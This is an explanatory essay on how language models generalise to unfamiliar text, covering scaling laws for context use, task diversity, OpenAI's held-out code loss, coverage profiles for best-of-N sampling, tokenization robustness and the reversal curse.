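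The theory also predicts how much more data a model needs to benefit from longer contexts. On TinyStories, a model should need about 3.4 times as much data to use tokens 40 positions back as to use tokens 20 positions back, and from there its loss should improve in the same way. The curves of loss against data should therefore coincide once each is rescaled for its context length, and they nearly did. Cagnetta and colleagues also checked the assumption about learning within the horizon. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, once a model had far more data than it needed to detect the relevant correlations, its remaining error shrank faster than the law predicts for the overall loss.

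In the earlier example of a billion training sequences, doubling the typical literal overlap from 10 tokens to 20 would take a billion times as much data, while doubling the prediction horizon takes about 3.4 times as much on TinyStories and 3.7 times as much on WikiText. Overlap grows with the logarithm of the training set's size because every extra token must match exactly. The horizon grows as a power of that size because every sentence with "accountant" and "ledger" a dozen words apart contributes to the same statistic, whatever the words in between.

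A longer horizon reduces loss only modestly, since distant tokens add less information than near ones. Halving the excess loss would take about 42 times as much data on TinyStories and 136 times as much on WikiText.

These experiments reached horizons of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the law holds that far. There is some reason to doubt it, because the correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the prediction used only the first. Cagnetta and colleagues also note that on artificial hierarchical data, a different type of network can learn faster than this kind of law allows, so the exponent may not be a limit for every method.

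The law is also about average loss on new text from the same source. Under it, the typical Wikipedia article becomes more predictable, but the model could still predict text on a subject that comes up once in a trillion tokens as badly as before.

### More tasks or more examples of the same tasks

A developer can double a training set by adding more examples of the tasks it already contains or by adding new tasks. *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines the difference in an early experiment on whether in-context learning extends to tasks outside the training set.

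Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each training sequence contained several inputs, also lists of eight numbers, and their outputs. The experimenters computed each output by multiplying each number in the input by the matching number in the hidden list, summing the products and adding random noise. The model had to predict the output for the next input. The experimenters fixed the set of hidden lists for training in advance, varied how many lists it contained, and tested the model on new ones.

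There are two good strategies for such a problem. One is to remember the lists from training, find those that fit the examples in the prompt, and average their predictions. The other is *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden list from the examples and works for any list. With few training tasks, the Transformer used something like the first strategy and failed on new tasks. Above roughly 2^14 (about 16,000) training tasks, its answers were close to those of ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

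The missing mass, or the chance that the next task is new, was 1 on both sides of the threshold, whether the training set had 16 tasks or a million, because the hidden lists are made of arbitrary real numbers and a new list practically never repeats an old one. The model learned a different method on each side of the threshold. The training distribution contains only the training lists, so remembering them is the best strategy for it. The model therefore generalised by learning a method that was not optimal for its training distribution.

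Later work supports the existence of a threshold but suggests it is less fixed. *Asymptotic Theory of In-Context Learning by Linear Attention* (Lu, Letey et al., 2024) derives a similar transition mathematically for a simplified network, measuring the number of tasks relative to the number of dimensions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland et al., 2025) reports that models trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behaved like ridge regression, then specialised in their training tasks as training continued. In that range, whether a model can solve a new task depends on when training stops.

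These results are all for linear regression, so we can't apply the figure of 16,000 to web text, where nobody knows how to count the tasks. But they do show that the variety of a training set can matter more than its size. The fragment-swapping experiments of Chang and colleagues suggest the same, because the model needed particular combinations of tokens to share contexts, and extra copies of one combination would not have helped.

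### OpenAI's record of loss on unseen code

Laboratories rarely publish how well their largest models predict unseen text. OpenAI did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post in which its chief scientist argues for comparing developers' models by this measure (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor, and considers progress on this task central to understanding how AI is progressing. The post gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI held out of training.

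OpenAI reports the loss as *log-perplexity*. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), this is the cross-entropy loss in natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) lists three approximate values from the post, which the table below also gives in bits. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens.

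| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |

These small differences add up over a file of 1,000 tokens, where the later model's total surprise is about 330 bits lower than GPT-3.5's. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

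Most of the improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio ranges from roughly four to ten depending on how one fits the trend.

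If the code was really absent from the training sets, the later models assign more probability to text they have not seen, which is fairly direct evidence of better predictive coverage. Literal overlap grows too slowly to explain the change easily.

The qualification about training sets matters. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models of up to 344 million parameters, trained on web text to which the experimenters had added copies of a mathematics test. With even one copy, a model could reach a lower loss than it could have with unlimited training on the clean text. A company's private code is less likely than a public benchmark to end up in training data, so it makes a good test. But Pachocki's set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and it covers only one kind of text. A model that has become better at predicting OpenAI's code may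 have improved much less on, say, Icelandic poetry.

The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, but calls this unlikely. It also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer on average, each one carries more information and is harder to predict. An unchanged model would then appear to get worse, which would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and 2025 and make the earlier part of the curve look too flat and the break in 2026 too sharp.

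Anthropic's data make it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artifact. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, although the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so we can compare the shapes of the curves but not the values.

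### Why the record does not isolate the effect of more data

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of larger training sets. Much else changed from one model to the next, including the network's size and design, the training procedure and the choice of text.

The scaling law is a reason to doubt that larger training sets alone caused the faster fall in loss. If a training set grows by the same factor every year, the excess loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the annual fall in loss should get smaller. An annual fall that became seven times larger means that either the training sets suddenly began to grow much faster or something else improved.

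We can't infer the amount of data from the loss either, because the answer depends on the entropy rate of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. Suppose the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 came entirely from more data, and the TinyStories exponent of 0.185 applied to code. If the entropy rate of the code is 0.5 in the same units, the excess loss fell from 0.41 to 0.26, which would take about 12 times as much data. If the entropy rate is 0.7, the excess loss fell from 0.21 to 0.06, which would take about 870 times as much. We also have no particular reason to expect code to have the same exponent as children's stories.

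*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity that had become available in the meantime. Gw doesn't claim to know that this is right but considers it the default hypothesis. It fits the timing well, and also the blog's observation that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. If gw is right, the break in the curve is partly a delayed return to an older trend.

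Not all of the progress from data is due to having more of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of public model designs and public corpora, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tried, newer corpora reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7.

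The newer corpora were far larger, but their makers also filtered them much more carefully. The 2019 corpus had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. One of the 2025 corpora came from scrapes of the whole web, from which a trained classifier selected the text most likely to improve a model. The compared models were trained with the same amount of computation, which limits how many tokens they can read, so much of the gain probably came from better text. Patel and Han also had to measure performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not have fairly compared models trained on different corpora.

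They suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. A developer who filters very strictly also has to train on the same documents many times, which works worse than using a larger, less selective corpus. So quantity may matter more at OpenAI's scale than in these experiments. Estimates for the whole field are no more precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines better algorithms and better data under "software progress", and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of its speed by nearly a factor of ten.

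The choice of training text could also lower OpenAI's loss without making the model better at unfamiliar inputs in general. Raschka says that laboratories adjust the share of code in the training mixture, among other things. If a developer raises that share, loss on held-out code should fall even if the total number of tokens stays the same, because the training text is now more like the test text. Under the second view, the held-out code has become less out-of-distribution. The model might do no better on other kinds of text, or might do worse.

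Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and Techkoll quotes Kaplan as writing that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased the abilities of Anthropic's models while barely changing their loss. A model can therefore get much better at unfamiliar problems without getting better at predicting unfamiliar text.

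To isolate the effect of training-set size, a developer would have to train the same design on larger and larger samples from one source, with the same token vocabulary and training procedure, and test every model on the same held-out text. Cagnetta and colleagues did this with small models. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart to show training computation instead of the date. That would help, but computation grows with the size of the network as well as with the number of tokens. A chart of loss against the number of distinct training tokens, for otherwise similar models, would come closer to an answer, but OpenAI has not published one.

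## When a model covers whole answers despite a poor sequence-level loss

A small loss on each token can add up to a large one over a long answer. Suppose a model's loss is only 0.01 bits per token above the entropy rate. Over 1,000 tokens, the excess comes to 10 bits on average, a factor of about a thousand in probability. But two very different models could both have that average:

- Model A gives every true answer about a thousandth of its true probability.
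- Model B gives 99% of true answers roughly the right probability, and falls short by 1,000 bits on the remaining 1%.

Getting any particular true answer from model A would take about a thousand times as many samples as getting it from the source. Model B would produce 99% of true answers about as often as the source does, and the other 1% almost never. So whether small per-token errors make long answers too rare to sample in practice depends on how the errors are spread over answers, which the loss doesn't show.

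### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that does show it. Let p be the source, q the model, x a prompt and y a complete response drawn from the source. The *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The profile is the share of true responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, so lower is better. At N = 100, it is 100% for model A and 1% for model B. At N = 2,000, it is 0% for model A and still 1% for model B.

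The KL divergence for whole responses depends on the same ratio. It is the mean of log(p/q), while Cov_N is the share of responses for which log(p/q) is at least log N, which is the tail of the same distribution. A small mean limits how heavy the tail can be, and for N above e ≈ 2.718,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}.$$

Both logarithms must have the same base, so we use log₂ when the divergence is in bits. The bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions but can be very loose for others. Models A and B both have a divergence of about 10 bits. At N = 1,000, the bound is above 100%, so it is uninformative. It falls to 10% only when N reaches about 2^100, although model B leaves only 1% uncovered even at N = 2.

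Judging by this bound alone, reaching all but a share ε of the true responses would take about 2^(KL/ε) attempts. The divergence for a whole sequence usually grows with its length, so the number of attempts would grow exponentially with length, which is another form of the worry about compounding errors.

### Choosing the best of N answers

In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N responses to the same prompt, and a test picks the best one, for example by running a program or checking a final number. If each response has a 1% chance of being right, at least one is right 63% of the time with 100 responses and 95% of the time with 300.

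*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure of coverage, the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best response. If that average is C, C/ε attempts per prompt are enough to succeed on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With C = 50 and ε = 1%, that is 5,000 attempts. But a single prompt that the model can never answer makes C infinite, whereas the coverage profile counts such a prompt only in proportion to how often it occurs.

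Chen and colleagues show that the coverage profile limits how far best-of-N sampling can fall short of the source. If Cov_K is at most one half for some threshold K, and the model makes at least 2K · ln(1/ε) attempts, its success rate falls below the source's by at most Cov_K + ε. For K = 100 and ε = 1%, this requires about 920 attempts. If the model leaves 3% of true responses uncovered at that threshold, its success rate is at most 4 percentage points below the source's.

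Conversely, for every model and every N, there is a test on which best-of-N falls short of the source by at least half of Cov_2N. The test accepts only responses to which the model gives at most 1/(2N) of their probability under the source, so N attempts find an acceptable response at most half as often as one draw from the source does. Good coverage is therefore necessary for success on every possible task. But such a test may never come up in practice, so a model with poor coverage can still do well on a particular task.

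### Large divergence from rare events

Chen and colleagues construct a case in which the KL divergence has to grow with length while coverage stays good. There are two prompts. After the common one, every token is a fair coin flip. After the rare one, which has probability 1/(2n), every token comes from a coin biased towards either heads or tails, and the model must learn which from its training set. At least half of all training sets of n sequences don't contain the rare prompt, so they don't show which way the coin is biased. Whatever the model guesses, it will be wrong for one of the two possible biases, and the error adds to the KL divergence at each of the H tokens.

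They state that, for some source of this kind, the divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 0.25. The construction in their proof seems to give a constant of about 0.16 instead of 0.25, but the divergence still grows in proportion to H. The uncovered share can't exceed 1/(2n), the probability of the rare prompt, however long the responses are.

An even simpler case is a biased coin that lands on "success" with probability 0.001. Suppose a model is fitted to 500 tosses. The chance that none of them is a success is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If there are none, the model that best fits the data gives success a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the true coin is infinite, because the true coin does sometimes land on success. But the model leaves only 0.001 of the probability uncovered, at every N from 2 upwards.

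In the other 39% of cases, the training set contains at least one success, so the model estimates the probability of success as at least 1/500. That is too high, but overestimates don't hurt coverage, and Cov_2 is zero. In general, for n tosses of any such coin, the uncovered share is at most about ln(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. The model learns roughly how often success occurs, unless success is so rare that missing it barely affects coverage. This is the missing mass again, and here it reduces coverage only by the probability of the missing item.

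### Why sequence length drops out

The main theorem extends this from coins to models in general. It is about the model with the lowest training loss among all those available to the training procedure. Let M(α) be the number of reference models needed so that every available model is within α of one of them in the log-probability of every response. For N of at least 8, any ε above zero and some constant c, the uncovered share satisfies

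$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\ln N}\left(\frac{\ln M(\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right) + \frac{\ln M(c \ln N) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor, so the theorem predicts how coverage improves but not its actual value.

More training sequences shrink both terms, and so does a larger N. The first term has a factor of 1/ln N, so going from 16 attempts to 256 halves it. The second shrinks because fewer reference models are needed when they only have to be roughly right. An earlier imitation-learning result by Foster and colleagues implies a bound without H, but that bound barely improves as N grows.

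The proof shows why H doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a million training responses come from the source, there are 2^1,000 available models, and one of them leaves 5% of true responses uncovered at N = 1,024.

1. About 5% of the training responses, or 50,000, should be among those the model fails to cover.
2. Each of these gives the model at least 10 bits more surprise than the source has, which adds up to 500,000 bits.
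3. The model can win some of this back by giving other responses more probability than the source does, but its probabilities have to sum to 1, which limits the gain. Suppose we count only 2 of the bits lost on each uncovered response. Even then, with 99.9% probability, none of the 2^1,000 models has a total surprise more than about 2,000 bits below the source's.
4. The remaining 8 bits or more on each of the 50,000 uncovered responses add up to at least 400,000 bits, far more than 2,000. The source is itself one of the available models and has a much lower training loss, so training would not select the model with the 5% gap.

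By the same arithmetic, the model that training selects can leave only a few hundred of the million training responses uncovered. A response counts as uncovered when the model falls short on it by at least 10 bits, so a shortfall of 10 bits counts the same as one of 10,000. The KL divergence, by contrast, averages in the full shortfall, which can be proportional to H.

Coverage can still depend on the sequence length H through the number of available models, M. For linear models with few parameters, this dependence is only logarithmic. For linear models with very many parameters, M can grow quickly with H, so Chen and colleagues prove a separate bound that replaces H with a measure of how much the next token varies given its prefix, summed over the sequence. In ordinary text, most tokens are almost certain and only a few are pivotal, like the forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues found,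 so this sum may be much smaller than H. If the sum grows in proportion to H, the model needs at least about H training sequences before its coverage is any good.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss, but real training makes a series of small adjustments. The simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, can leave a share of roughly H/(n ln N) uncovered after one pass through n sequences, even when few tokens are uncertain. On some prompts, the adjustment for a whole sequence grows with H, so the steps must be small to keep training stable. Other prompts then take about H steps to learn. Dividing each adjustment by its size removes H from the bound. Adam, a widely used training method, does something similar, but Chen and colleagues only speculate that it has the same benefit.

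### Finding paths through graphs

Nobody knows p for real text, so nobody can compute the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues therefore trained small GPT-2-like networks on a task whose source they had written themselves. Each prompt lists the connections of a layered graph and names a start and a goal, and the model has to write a path from the start to the goal. Some nodes are dead ends. Where several paths are valid, the source chooses among them by a rule that the model must imitate.

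One experiment varied the length of the path, with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and goal. At every length, 94% of the graphs had a single valid path. In another 5%, half of the layers offered a choice of two nodes, and the source chose by a rule too hard for the model to learn from the 512,000 training examples. In the last 1%, four layers offered a choice, and the source chose at random. By the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the number of layers, but the coverage profile at N = 16 was about the same for all three lengths.

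A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that a model has learned everything except the hard rule and guesses at each choice. Each guess adds 1 bit of loss, so the loss on hard graphs is 4, 8 or 12 bits, depending on path length. Averaged over all graphs, the divergence is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 bits. But hard graphs make up 5% of graphs at every length, so the uncovered share at N = 16 is always 5%. The upper bound on that share based on KL divergence is 8% for the shortest paths and 23% for the longest.

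This experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because the experimenters fixed the share of hard graphs at 5% for every length. If every graph had contained hard choices in half of its layers, longer paths would have been much harder to cover. Even within the 5%, a model that guesses finds the source's path once in 16 attempts with 8 layers, but only once in 4,096 with 24. Coverage doesn't depend on length when the errors are confined to a fixed share of the prompts, as model B's are.

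### When coverage gets worse as the loss improves

In the other experiment, every graph had eight middle layers, two of which offered a choice, so there were four valid paths. For 90% of the graphs, the source chose odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers. For the other 10%, it did the opposite. Telling the two kinds of graph apart required working out whether a sum over half of the nodes was odd or even, which was too difficult for the model. Chen and colleagues first trained the model on a balanced mixture that included both kinds, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture.

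The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. The coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, because the model lowered its loss by neglecting the rarer kind of graph. The table gives calculated rather than measured figures for a simplified version with two possible models, neither of which can tell the graphs apart. One gives each rule's path half of the probability, and the other matches the 90/10 mixture.

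| | Even split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Uncovered share at N = 4 | 0% | 10% |
| Right path in 1 attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Right path in 4 attempts | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Right path in 8 attempts | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The model with the lower divergence is much better if the user wants one answer, but worse if the user can check eight. This fits the measurements, in which KL divergence predicted best-of-N success about as well as coverage for small N, but less well for large N.

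A developer who picks the saved version of a model with the lowest loss may therefore pick the wrong one for repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament instead. It compares each candidate with each rival by counting the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate does. The winner is the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. This method doesn't require knowing the source's probabilities, and in the graph experiment it selected better models for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

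Some of the same researchers have tested the idea on an ordinary language model. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on mathematics and code, but skipped the examples whose loss had fallen the most since fine-tuning began, so as to focus training on responses that the model still covered poorly. Since they could not measure the coverage profile, they used the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this share rose in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, in the best case from 24% to 41%. Success on a single attempt rose in some cases and fell in others.

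The better coverage also helped later reinforcement learning, which can only reward correct answers that the model produces. On one coding benchmark, the model trained with TailSFT started out slightly worse on single attempts, at 51.4% versus 53.0%. After the same reinforcement learning, it led by 73.5% to 69.6%. In all five such comparisons, TailSFT gave a higher single-attempt score after reinforcement learning, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

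In an extreme case, a model never produces the answer that reinforcement learning would reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training models to produce a particular quotation by rewarding them only when they did so. Models that had learned the quotation beforehand soon produced it reliably, but those that gave it almost no probability at the start never learned to.

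Good coverage at the start is not always enough either. Huang and colleagues prove that a basic form of reinforcement learning can lose it. In their example, the initial model needs at most about six attempts to produce the best response. As training proceeds, the average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small as other fairly good responses displace it. Training then almost stops, because the model hardly ever produces the response it should learn from. A penalty for moving away from the initial model doesn't prevent this, but it can be prevented by repeatedly resetting the penalty so that it is measured from the most recent version of the model.

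### What the theory takes for granted

The main theorem assumes that one of the available models matches the source exactly. No network matches human writing exactly, and a small mismatch can be enough to change which model training selects. Suppose that every prompt is a question with two equally likely answers, and that only two models are available. One gives the answers probabilities of 44% and 56% on every question, which adds 0.01 bits per question to the loss but covers every answer. The other matches the source exactly except on one question in a thousand, where it gives one of the two answers less than a thousandth of its true probability. This adds only about 0.005 bits per question on average, so with enough data, training selects the second model, which leaves 0.05% of true responses uncovered.

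Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen in general when the source isn't among the available models. If the set of models is convex in a certain sense, coverage depends instead on how well the best available model covers the source, but neural networks don't generally meet that condition. Rohatgi and colleagues' result also remains a concern, since a mismatch with the source can make errors grow with length. The tournament doesn't need an exact match, but it chooses among a few finished models rather than training one.

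The theory also assumes that the source already covers the task. If the source answers correctly 10% of the time, a model that leaves a share ε of the source's responses uncovered can miss a share of up to 10ε of the correct ones. If the source is right one time in a thousand, that rises to 1,000ε. For the coin with a success rate of 0.001, a model that leaves only 0.001 of the responses uncovered may give success zero probability, and then it will never produce one, however many samples are drawn. The guarantee is therefore no use to anyone who wants a success. The winning playthroughs that random button presses produce once in a googol attempts are a more extreme case.

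The coverage profile is too strict in one respect. It measures coverage of exact responses, so a model that always phrases a correct proof differently from the source would count as not covering it. When only the final answer matters, covering the answers is enough, and this can be much easier.

Finally, the results average over prompts from the training distribution. If one prompt in a thousand asks about Icelandic poetry, a model can cover none of the responses to those prompts and still leave only 0.1% uncovered overall. For a user who asks only about Icelandic poetry, the model would fail every time. Chen and colleagues note that the theory can allow for a different mix of prompts by including an extra factor, which would be 1,000 for this user.

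## Which kinds of unfamiliar input cause errors

The five views lead to different predictions about which unusual prompts a model will get wrong. If errors come from text missing from the training set, any new wording is risky, but if they come from broken patterns, new wording should do little harm as long as the pattern is familiar. The most useful experiments change only one property of the input. Some changes hardly affect accuracy, while others reduce it from 100% to almost zero.

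### Benchmarks and the words in the training text

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, tested whether models do better on a benchmark when their training text uses its words more often. They trained models of 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters on samples of four web corpora, from 8.5 to 60 billion tokens, and gave them ten benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt. They measured how well the word frequencies in each corpus matched those in each benchmark:

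$$H = -\sum_{w} p_{\text{benchmark}}(w)\,\log p_{\text{corpus}}(w).$$

This is a cross-entropy for single words without context, so a lower value means a closer match. It is the same as the second view's measure of distance, except that it doesn't account for word order.

About 99.9% of the benchmark words occurred in every corpus, so missing words can't explain differences in scores. However, scores often tracked how frequently the words occurred. The table gives the cross-entropy and then the score for models with 1.33 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens. ARC Easy consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text, and in BLiMP, it chooses which of two similar sentences is grammatical.

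| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 11.19, 65.87% | 11.55, 63.17% | 11.65, 54.55% |
| HellaSwag | 11.20, 40.21% | 11.06, 40.75% | 11.04, 41.29% |
| BLiMP | 12.87, 80.89% | 12.42, 61.01% | 12.66, 80.48% |

On both the science questions and HellaSwag, the corpus that most closely matched the test gave the best score. For the science questions, this was FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational value. For HellaSwag, it was C4, an older and less selective corpus, so the results aren't simply due to one corpus being better than the others.

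More data also helped when the match stayed the same. For a 400-million-parameter model, going from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu left the cross-entropy for ARC Easy at 11.19 but raised the score from 57.00% to 62.42%. Chung and Kim attribute the gain to each relevant word appearing more often in training. But the larger dataset also contained more facts and more sentence patterns, and more data lengthens the prediction horizon, so the result doesn't show that word frequency caused the gain.

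The comparison between corpora is also weak evidence of a cause. For the largest models, the ranking of three corpora by cross-entropy matched their ranking by score on all eight benchmarks that Chung and Kim plotted. These matches may not be independent, because the benchmarks fall into roughly two groups, academic questions that favour FineWeb-Edu and everyday situations that favour C4. A single ranking of three would match by chance one time in six, so if there are only two independent matches, both would occur by chance one time in 36.

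A corpus with more science words also has more science in it. If the cross-entropies are in bits, the gap of 0.46 on ARC Easy means that the typical benchmark word is only about 1.4 times as common in FineWeb-Edu as in C4. That alone seems unlikely to add 11 percentage points. Chung and Kim trained on five separate samples of each of three corpora and got nearly the same scores across samples of the same corpus, which rules out sampling noise but not a difference in content. A better test would add the benchmark's words to the corpus in random order. This would improve the match as much as adding science textbooks with the same word counts, so it should raise scores as much if word frequency were the cause. Chung and Kim propose adding synthetic sentences that contain the rare benchmark words.

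The measure counts words but ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "the cat sat" from "sat cat the". Grammar depends on that difference. On BLiMP, a grammar test, DCLM was the closest match by this measure but did worst by almost 20 points. Chung and Kim also found no consistent relationship between word overlap and scores across languages.

How hard a prefix is depends on its ambiguity as well as its rarity. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes an experiment in which the next token depended only on the previous two, and its true probabilities were known. Among pairs of tokens that occurred equally often in training, the models' predictions were worse for the more ambiguous pairs. A rare prefix with one possible continuation can therefore be easier than a common one with many.

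### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

The software that splits text into tokens always splits a given word the same way. The word "cat" might always be one token, although the vocabulary also allows "c" + "at", "ca" + "t" and "c" + "a" + "t". A text of 100 such words can be split in 4^100 ways, and the model trains on only one of them. A tester can therefore change almost every token without changing a letter of the text.

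Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks whose text was split into tokens in unusual ways. With words divided at random, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual score on average, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. With every character as a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

These averages make the weaker models look better than they are, because guessing already earns points on multiple-choice questions. OLMo 2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% on ARC Easy when its input was split into single characters, and guessing would score about 25%, since most of the questions have four options. Robustness also varies by language, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

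Qwen's result is still hard to reconcile with the first view. Compared token by token, these inputs differ from everything in the training set almost from the first word, yet they do little harm. The simplest version of the second view has the same problem, because a source that always divides words into tokens in the standard way gives any other division a probability of zero.

Some unfamiliar ways of splitting the text even improved the results. Llama 3.1 normally splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, and accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting the text into single characters raised accuracy on counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and on describing what code does from 68.6% to 82.9%.

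The models that had only been pretrained failed completely. Given a request for a recipe in single characters, one wrote "I aam glade tio hear" and then kept repeating itself. At best, 32% of the words these models produced were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came in the first stage of post-training, which used example chats.

Zheng and colleagues think pretrained and chat models both understand the text but treat it as full of misspellings. A pretrained model continues the document in the same style, so it misspells words too, and its own misspellings then become part of the prefix. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with wrong totals. A chat model has learned that its answer is a separate turn and needn't copy the user's style. When Zheng and colleagues varied the fine-tuning of a small model, they found that this separation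 between request and response was the key factor. The fifth view explains the result best, because input that severely disrupts a model before one stage of training is harmless afterward.

### A known fact from the other direction

The *reversal curse* is a failure on prompts that look ordinary. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. For some facts the description always came first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and for others the name always came first.

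| Order in training | Same order in the question | Opposite order in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the order was reversed, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did larger models.

The training loss may explain this. When a text gives a name before the description, the model learns to predict the description from the name, and the loss doesn't measure how well it could predict the name from the description. These are separate prediction problems, even though a person would see the same fact in both sentences.

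The effect also appears with real facts, but it is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When asked to name the celebrity child of the parents it had identified, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues allowed ten attempts per question. This evidence is less conclusive than the fine-tuning experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private people.

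*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects to treating the reversal curse as a failure of logic, on the grounds that sentences in natural language can rarely be reversed without changing their meaning. "Night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. Training on such text gives a model little basis for treating order as irrelevant. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts a question as a fair test only if it uses the proper inverse relation, such as "child of" for "parent of". The questions about composers and parents meet that condition, so the model's answers to them are still wrong, even if the objection explains why a model might not reverse a statement automatically.

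Later work has clarified when the failure occurs:

- The fact's location matters. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used the same kind of celebrity data with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the whole training set in the prompt, the model got nearly all the reversed questions right. After fine-tuning on the same data, it scored near zero on questions with four options, which is worse than guessing, because it always preferred names that it had learned to produce as answers.
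- Related facts can help. Lampinen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on a consistent set of facts about invented categories, and there it did better than chance on reversals. Adding the model's own rephrasings and inferences to the training data helped much more.
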